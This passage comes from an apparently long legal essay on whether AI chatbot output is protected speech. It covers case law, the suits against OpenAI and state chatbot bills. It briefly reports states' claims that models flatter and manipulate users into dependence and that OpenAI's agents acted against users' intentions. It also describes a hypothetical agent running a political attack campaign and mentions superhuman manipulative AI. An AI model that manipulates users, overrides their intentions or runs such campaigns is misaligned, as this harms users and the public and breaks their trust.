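He also warns that courts would have to reconsider protection for photographs, because "the camera does all the work". The Supreme Court heard a similar argument in a copyright case over Napoleon Sarony's 1882 photograph of Oscar Wilde. A company that had copied the picture claimed that the camera was the author, but Sarony won because he had posed Wilde and selected the costume and draperies. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute builds on the case to propose that courts ask how much a person contributed to an AI output and how well she could have predicted it. An artist who generated hundreds of images and arranged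 a few could claim First Amendment protection as a speaker for the selection and arrangement, but not for the images themselves. This test would give judges a way to draw the line that Barthold says they cannot draw. But copyright is an awkward guide, because the First Amendment covers many things that nobody can copyright, including the drug prices in *Virginia Pharmacy*.

Barthold is more persuasive when he says that judges would be bad at measuring choice. He asks whether a *New York Times* editor would lose protection for running an article on a gut feeling, as a favour or on the toss of a coin. Courts shouldn't investigate an editor's reasons. Still, an editor who tosses a coin knows which article he is printing, and Barrett asked whether a person had made the choice, regardless of how good his reasons were.

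Under Barthold's rule, a human choice anywhere in the chain, "even way, way up", is enough, and a court should then ask only whether the end product is expressive. But every AI system has people somewhere in its history, so requiring a human choice excludes nothing, and the only remaining test is whether the product is expressive. If courts judge that by the product's effect on readers, as Barthold does elsewhere in the paper, his argument about editors is hard to distinguish from his argument about readers.

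### General policies and particular answers

A company can choose a general policy without choosing each sentence that results from it, and *Moody* protects the policy more clearly than the individual sentences. Kagan wrote that individual posts may come from third parties, "but the larger offering is the platform's". She also rejected the argument that platforms had no rights because nobody would attribute a particular post to them. By the same reasoning, if a state ordered an AI company to change how its model treats climate change, the company could object without having to show that it intended any particular answer.

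An AI firm would have a weaker claim that a sentence no employee foresaw was its own speech than that its policy for the model was. Barthold does not separate the two claims, and says that AI firms have protection "for LLM outputs". The claim about policy is enough to challenge a law that dictates a model's opinions. In a suit over what a chatbot told one teenager, he would need the claim about the sentence, unless he relied on the listener's right instead.

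Search engines may be a closer comparison than parades, because their engineers, like AI developers, set general rules and never see most of the results. Barthold's paper cites no search-engine case, but Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk argued in 2012 that the First Amendment protects search results, and some courts have taken that view. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal judge in Oklahoma treated Google's ranking of a website as a protected opinion. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a judge in New York dismissed a suit by pro-democracy activists who said that Baidu, a Chinese search engine, had kept their work out of its American results. He compared Baidu to a newspaper editor. But the activists had alleged that Baidu deliberately disfavoured their politics, so he did not have to decide whether the First Amendment protects search results when a company has made no such choice.

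Francesca Procaccini and Wendy Tam group search engines with AI that generates content. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*, they argue that the First Amendment covers algorithms that craft what people see online. Barrett was more cautious and named Google Search among the functions that would complicate a court's analysis. Traditional search also directs users to pages that others published, whereas a chatbot composes the answer.

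### Critics of the editorial argument

Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, argue that the older reasoning about algorithms fails once machine learning replaces rules that people write. In their view, people speak only when they know, at the moment of speaking, what they are saying. A programmer who writes explicit rules can know what a program will produce, but one who trains a model cannot, because the model derives its own rules from examples and works with probabilities. A platform that uses such a model to remove hate speech will inevitably publish some of it, without being able to know where or when. Austin and Levy are mainly concerned with ranking, recommending and removing posts, but a chatbot would fail their test at least as clearly.

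The principle would defeat Barthold's editorial argument, but it is hard to reconcile with *Moody*, where Kagan knew that algorithms sorted the feeds and still called the platforms' choices expressive. Austin and Levy reply, correctly, that she was working from an undeveloped record. The principle is also hard to reconcile with *Hurley*, since parade organisers cannot know what every marcher will shout. Similarly, a magazine that prints one article by mistake still exercises editorial judgment over the others.

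In their *National Affairs* essay "The Post-human First Amendment", John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn object to the precedents themselves. Littlejohn summarises the essay in *The First Amendment as Suicide Pact* and credits its constitutional arguments to Ehrett. They oppose speech rights for corporations, and they think courts have treated too much conduct as expression and were wrong to protect commercial advertising. Littlejohn fears that a carmaker could one day resist safety rules for self-driving cars by arguing that the rules limit its algorithms' "speech".

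Barthold has an easy answer about cars, since braking is not an expressive product. His main reply is that Ehrett and Littlejohn would discard so many rulings that nobody could foresee the consequences, which he finds an odd ambition for conservatives. They trace companies' speech rights to *Citizens United* (2010), but he points out that the Court had protected such rights decades earlier, in cases including *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). He says they build on Barrett's concurrence, but it gives them limited help, since she wrote there that corporations have First Amendment rights because they are made up of human beings.

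Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, shares some of their alarm but largely agrees with Barthold about current law. She concludes that existing doctrine protects AI-generated content and platforms' editorial choices, which is why she wants courts to rebuild it. Her agreement supports Barthold's reading of the law more strongly than an ally's would, because she dislikes the result.

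Megan Iorio thinks that some design choices are expressive and many are not, and she told the September briefing that the difficulty will be telling them apart. Her approach is closer to *Moody* than a single rule for every design choice would be. Jackson similarly wrote that courts must examine how each regulated activity actually works before they decide whether it is expression. A company's instructions about climate change would probably qualify as expression, while its schedule for sending notifications might not. This approach would create uncertainty, since companies would have to litigate one feature at a time.

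### How judges have used Barrett's question

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway relied on Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*. Barthold complains that some judges have treated the concurrence's list of questions as an excuse to jump to conclusions, and his podcast episode on it is titled *Barrett's Moody Concurrence: Oddly Popular, Wholly Wrong*. Besides *Garcia*, he names a North Carolina case against TikTok and *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

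*Bonta* concerned a California law that requires a parent's consent before a child can use a personalised feed. The Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice could not challenge the feed rules on behalf of its members, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. Meta, YouTube and TikTok then sued in their own names.

In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila, in San Jose, refused to block the law while those cases continue. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a hostile account that quotes his order, says he distinguished blocking posts, which is protected editing, from recommending them. Davila found that the companies had not shown "at this stage" that their feeds were expressive. The companies used algorithms to predict what each user would find engaging, and he wrote that relying on "number-crunching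 capabilities is not an expressive judgment".

Barthold's complaint about Barrett's influence would be only partly fair to Davila, who also relied on the footnote in which Kagan set aside feeds that respond solely to users. But Kagan left open whether the First Amendment protects such feeds, so the footnote did not require Davila's answer.

If a court drew the same line for chatbots, it might protect their refusals but not their answers, since a model also works by prediction. But Davila described algorithms that predict what will interest a user, while an AI company can also train its model on ratings from people who follow the company's instructions about what a good answer is. Barthold therefore has a better argument for chatbots than the platforms had for their feeds, at least on subjects where the instructions take a position.

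### AI agents

Barthold concedes that the editorial right may not cover AI agents. He does so while mocking a proposal to amend Minnesota's constitution so that the right to speak and publish "does not apply to artificial intelligence". He writes that a state cannot change the First Amendment that way, but that the sponsors may have been thinking of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another. Where the editorial right does not apply, he would rely on the reader's right, and he compares watching the agents to reading Russian propaganda on RT.

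In a harder example from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone tells an agent to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI", and the agent decides whom to attack, writes thousands of messages and tests which ones spread best. Under the essay's proposal, that person would have no First Amendment claim as the speaker of the messages, because she contributed nothing to any of them and could not have predicted what they would say. Under Barthold's rule, she probably would have a claim, because she chose the goal and started the agent.

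But people also built the agents on Moltbook and set them running. Barthold's concession about them makes sense only if a human choice can be too remote to count. He would then need a way to decide how remote is too remote, which is very close to the question he criticises Barrett for asking.

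## What would his argument mean for lawsuits and AI laws?

People who sue AI companies usually claim that the chatbot is a defective product, that the company's conduct hurt someone, or that the company breached a duty of care. They seldom say that they object to the chatbot's words, but Barthold thinks all three claims in effect punish speech. If he is right, many of these suits would have to pass strict scrutiny, and few of them could.

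### Products, conduct and duties of care

Barthold answers the product argument by comparing chatbots to books. "When a book binding explodes, call me," he writes. The closest precedent, which he does not cite, is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when they picked wild mushrooms to eat, and both became so ill they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, holding that product liability law covers physical things and not the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

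Plaintiffs can also use *Winter*. The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. A person can use a chatbot like a book, to learn about the history of mushrooms, but uploading a photograph of a mushroom and asking whether it is safe to eat is more like using a chart. Putnam had also neither written nor edited the encyclopedia, which an AI company can't easily say about its chatbot's answers if it claims editorial control over them.

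Persuading a court that AI is not a product would not end a suit. A California judge handling claims against social media companies ruled that their platforms were not products, but she let a negligence claim proceed and held that the First Amendment did not bar it.

Barthold accepts that a state may regulate conduct, for example by forbidding employers to use an LLM to discriminate by race in hiring. He objects when officials label speech as conduct, and he accuses both political sides of doing it. Progressives called it conduct when a designer refused to make wedding websites for gay couples, and conservatives called it conduct when platforms took down posts. The Supreme Court disagreed with the progressives in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) and with the conservatives in *Moody*. But *303 Creative* gives him limited help, because Colorado had agreed that the designer's websites were expressive,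 while the parties to a chatbot suit dispute whether AI output is anyone's expression.

Even the hiring example may be disputed. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued Colorado and Minnesota, making arguments similar to Barthold's. The Colorado suit challenges a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. If a court held that such a law dictates a model's opinions, states would be able to regulate much less of what companies do with AI.

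A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Barthold writes that when the product is speech, this becomes "a duty to censor". That phrase fairly describes a duty to keep a chatbot off certain subjects, but it fits a duty to alert a parent less well, since the alert removes no words from the conversation.

California courts, which are hearing many of the current cases, have ruled both ways on liability for injuries blamed on words. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to listeners who could find a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver, and the state's highest court held the station liable despite its First Amendment defence. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeals court rejected a suit by parents whose son had shot himself after listening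 to Ozzy Osbourne's records. A chatbot that tells one person what to do next while he is deciding whether to do it seems closer to the radio station than to the records.

Barthold concedes that a plaintiff might succeed where a model affirmatively facilitated a suicide, but he does not define facilitation. The Minnesota Supreme Court made a workable distinction in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which involved a man who posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. It held that the state could punish someone for assisting a suicide, even if he used only words, but not for merely encouraging one. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Government that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Under the Minnesota court's reasoning, some of those laws may be unconstitutional.

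Daniel Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, agrees with Barthold that the First Amendment protects much AI output, but says more about the liability that remains. He says that companies can still be liable for output in an unprotected category such as defamation, and that well-designed laws on matters like data collection could survive a First Amendment challenge.

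Lyons still thinks a claim like Megan Garcia's would probably fail. Garcia argued that she was suing over the app's design, but he concludes that the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. He compares her suit to *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred an emotional distress claim against people who had picketed a soldier's funeral with anti-gay signs. His comparison leaves out that the Court relied on the protesters speaking about public issues in a public place, whereas Garcia's son was having private conversations with a chatbot.

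### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faces dozens of claims that could test these arguments. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 suits alleging that ChatGPT caused mental health problems and pushed some users to suicide be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025, filed one of them. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and offered to help write a suicide note. If they can prove this, their case is closer than Garcia's to the facilitation Barthold has in mind.

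In the Florida State University cases, the victims' families are suing over information that ChatGPT gave to someone else. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of two people killed in the April 2025 shooting, sued in May 2026. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the gunman on weapons and on when and where he would find the most people, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It told a federal court that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has since asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A widow who is suing replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, Law360 reported.

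No court appears to have ruled on the speech defence in any of the OpenAI cases, and the reported decisions are about procedure. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, brought one of the suits. In April a federal judge refused to pause it while related cases continue in state court (Daily Journal, 2026). In September another federal judge returned Florida's own suit against OpenAI to state court (Dickerson, 2026).

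Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly accusing it of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Barthold's argument is a weak defence to this accusation because it protects what ChatGPT tells users, not what OpenAI tells customers about ChatGPT. A state can punish a misleading sales claim even if every answer the chatbot gives is protected speech. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Barthold accepts that states may regulate data practices.

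Bernard and Hendrix report that the states treat the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as a way to manipulate users and make them dependent. Barthold would also resist this part of the states' case, because he regards a chatbot's manner as an expressive choice by its maker.

### A New York bill on professional advice

Whether AI output is speech matters a great deal for bills like New York's S7263, introduced in 2025. It would bar chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that amounts to practising law, medicine or another licensed profession. The bill had not become law in March 2026, when Barthold called it the most draconian of the state measures on expert advice.

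A court following his approach would first ask whether the bill covers speech. An explanation of a lease or a rash is information, and in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. States may regulate professional conduct, such as surgery, even when it involves some speech. Barthold admits that the line between speech and conduct is fuzzy.

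The court would then ask whether the bill is content-based. It almost certainly is, because it would let a chatbot discuss baseball with a user but not the treatment of her tumour. New York would therefore have to show a compelling interest. Barthold barely discusses what interest the state might have and dismisses the bill as protectionism for lawyers and doctors. But bad medical advice can kill people, so a court could well accept that preventing it is a compelling interest.

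New York would have more trouble proving that no narrower rule would work. Barthold suggests it could instead ban false claims to hold a licence and statements that discourage people from consulting a doctor. It could perhaps also require a notice that a chatbot does not owe its users the duties a lawyer owes a client. As he reads the bill, it would discourage chatbots from explaining a statute or helping a patient think of questions for her doctor. He adds that poor people would lose most, because many cannot afford a professional.

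The bill may be narrower than he fears, since New York does not treat all legal information as legal practice. In 1967 its highest court allowed the sale of a nonlawyer's book on how to avoid probate, which gave general guidance and did not advise any particular reader. A chatbot's general explanation of wills resembles that book, so New York would have its best case for regulation when a chatbot advises a user about their own will.

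If AI output were not speech, New York would need only a legitimate purpose and a rational connection between that purpose and the bill. The state would not have to consider Barthold's narrower rules, and courts would probably uphold the bill. They might also uphold it under Peter Salib's weaker right to listen, since protecting patients is a legitimate reason.

Barthold expected more help from *Chiles v. Salazar*, a challenge to Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy", or treatment meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who only talks with her clients. It held that the ban, as applied to her, regulated speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have applied a stricter test.

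The decision makes it harder for a state to avoid the First Amendment by calling advice "treatment". But Colorado let counsellors take only one side of a dispute, while S7263 would silence chatbots whichever treatment they recommended. Justice Kagan wrote in a concurrence that a law that didn't favour one side would raise a harder question. Nobody doubted that Chiles herself was speaking, so the case also didn't address whether a chatbot's output is speech.

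### Children and companion chatbots

Barthold relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) for the rights of minors. California had banned the sale and rental of violent video games to children. The Supreme Court struck down the law and held that states have no "free-floating power to restrict ideas to which children may be exposed". The Court was unpersuaded by California's argument that games were different because the player takes part in the violence. Barthold expects courts to reach the same result for chatbots.

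He applies *Brown* to the GUARD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors. He calls the bill content-based because it singles out conversation that lawmakers consider too intimate or persuasive. He also calls it overbroad because a teenager might use such a chatbot for harmless role-play or to talk about religion. Andy Jung, his colleague at TechFreedom, also opposed bans in "Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots". Barthold is probably right that the bill covers a good deal of harmless conversation. But *Brown* concerned games with scripted dialogue, which parents and critics could examine in advance. A companion chatbot adapts to one child over months, and a court could find that this creates a danger the games did not.

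*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is the main obstacle to reading *Brown* so broadly. In that case, the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and it applied intermediate scrutiny even though the checks also burdened adults. Barthold reads the ruling as covering only material that is obscene for minors, which states could already keep from minors.

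Joel Thayer (2026) reads *Free Speech Coalition* much more broadly in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He takes the case to mean that a state that can regulate something offline may use ordinary means, including age checks, to regulate its online equivalent. He would require every chatbot user to open an account and prove her age, and would link children's accounts to a parent's. He compares this to a landowner's duty to fence a swimming pool that might attract children.

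However, the state must already have the relevant power. Texas had it because minors have no right to buy pornography. Thayer acknowledges this and suggests that states could rely on their power to protect children from deceptive business practices. That power would support a rule against a chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist, but it would less easily support an age check for a chatbot that helps with algebra.

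Thayer also argues that chatbots have weaker protection than social media because people don't debate their neighbours there. He writes that a chatbot is no more a public square than "a child's diary". A diary is a poor example because the First Amendment would certainly stop a state from telling a child what to write in one. He quotes Justice Clarence Thomas at length to show that the founders gave parents complete authority over what children hear, but doesn't mention that the passage comes from Thomas's dissent in *Brown*. He is more convincing when he advises legislatures to write rules that apply to all chatbots, whatever they discuss. Lyons, whose views are much closer to Barthold's, also thinks that content-neutral age checks would probably face only intermediate scrutiny.

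California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots without banning them for minors. A company must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and its chatbot must regularly remind minors to take a break. Barthold thinks the referral could survive strict scrutiny, because it serves a compelling interest by narrow means. He objects to the reminders, since "take a break" is advice rather than fact. He also objects to letting users sue over violations, because he expects this will lead companies to send crisis referrals at odd moments.

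Barthold objects most strongly to the requirement that companies have a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". He calls it censorship because it would cut off a troubled person mid-conversation. But the law does not clearly require the conversation to end, and he admits in a footnote that it could be read to let a chatbot keep talking as long as it does not make things worse. A court could avoid the constitutional problem by adopting that reading.

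Barthold would therefore allow more regulation than his attacks on these bills suggest. A state could set rules on data and cybersecurity, and could require chatbots to give crisis referrals without ending the conversation. It could also keep sexually explicit chats from minors, and he is open to banning chatbots from trying to persuade minors to commit suicide. He would have chatbots ask for proof of age only when a user requests material that minors have no right to see. He also favours parental controls, but would prefer Congress to encourage them rather than require them.

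The disagreement over notices is wider. Florida's SB 482, which died when the legislative session ended in March, would have required companion chatbots to tell minors every hour that the chatbot was not human. Barthold thinks that courts should apply strict scrutiny to such a rule, and that an hourly notice would be too burdensome even under a lighter test. Thayer thinks a notice that a chatbot is an AI would probably be lawful, and Lyons generally expects courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to disclosure rules.

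### Dangerous AI

In a footnote, Barthold addresses the possibility of a superhuman AI that wants to manipulate or harm people. He calls it so speculative that "it's hard to know what to do with it". He compares acting on it to stripping every newspaper of protection in case a Bond villain secretly takes them over. He adds that a more powerful government would only give a hostile AI more power to seize.

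Salib's case for safety regulation covers obedient AI models as well as hostile ones. A person could ask an obedient model for help making a weapon or attacking a computer network, and the dangerous thing would be the text or code in the answer. A law against such answers is content-based. If the First Amendment fully protects AI output, the government must defend that law under strict scrutiny, and Salib fears that many safety laws would fail.

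*Brown* gives him reason to worry, because the Court faulted California for not proving a direct causal link between violent games and harm to children. A government trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened could not offer that kind of proof. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied a demanding test and still upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, largely because it deferred to the government on national security. A narrow ban on instructions for biological weapons would have a good chance of being upheld even under Barthold's approach. A law like Michigan's SB 760, a bill against offering minors chatbots that are "foreseeably capable" of a long list of harms, would be much less likely to survive.

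The existing exceptions to free speech are hard to apply to AI output, because several of them depend on what the speaker intended. Federal law, for example, makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb if the teacher intends or knows that it will be used for a violent crime. An AI company will rarely intend or know this about a particular answer. Barthold says companies make an editorial choice when they train their models to refuse requests for help with illegal weapons, but he does not say whether a legislature could require them to do so.

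The states' October suits cite incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted against their users' intentions, and Iowa brought a separate claim over the company's testing of its agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Barthold's argument should not prevent laws against such behaviour, since breaking into a computer is not speech, whether a person or an AI does it.
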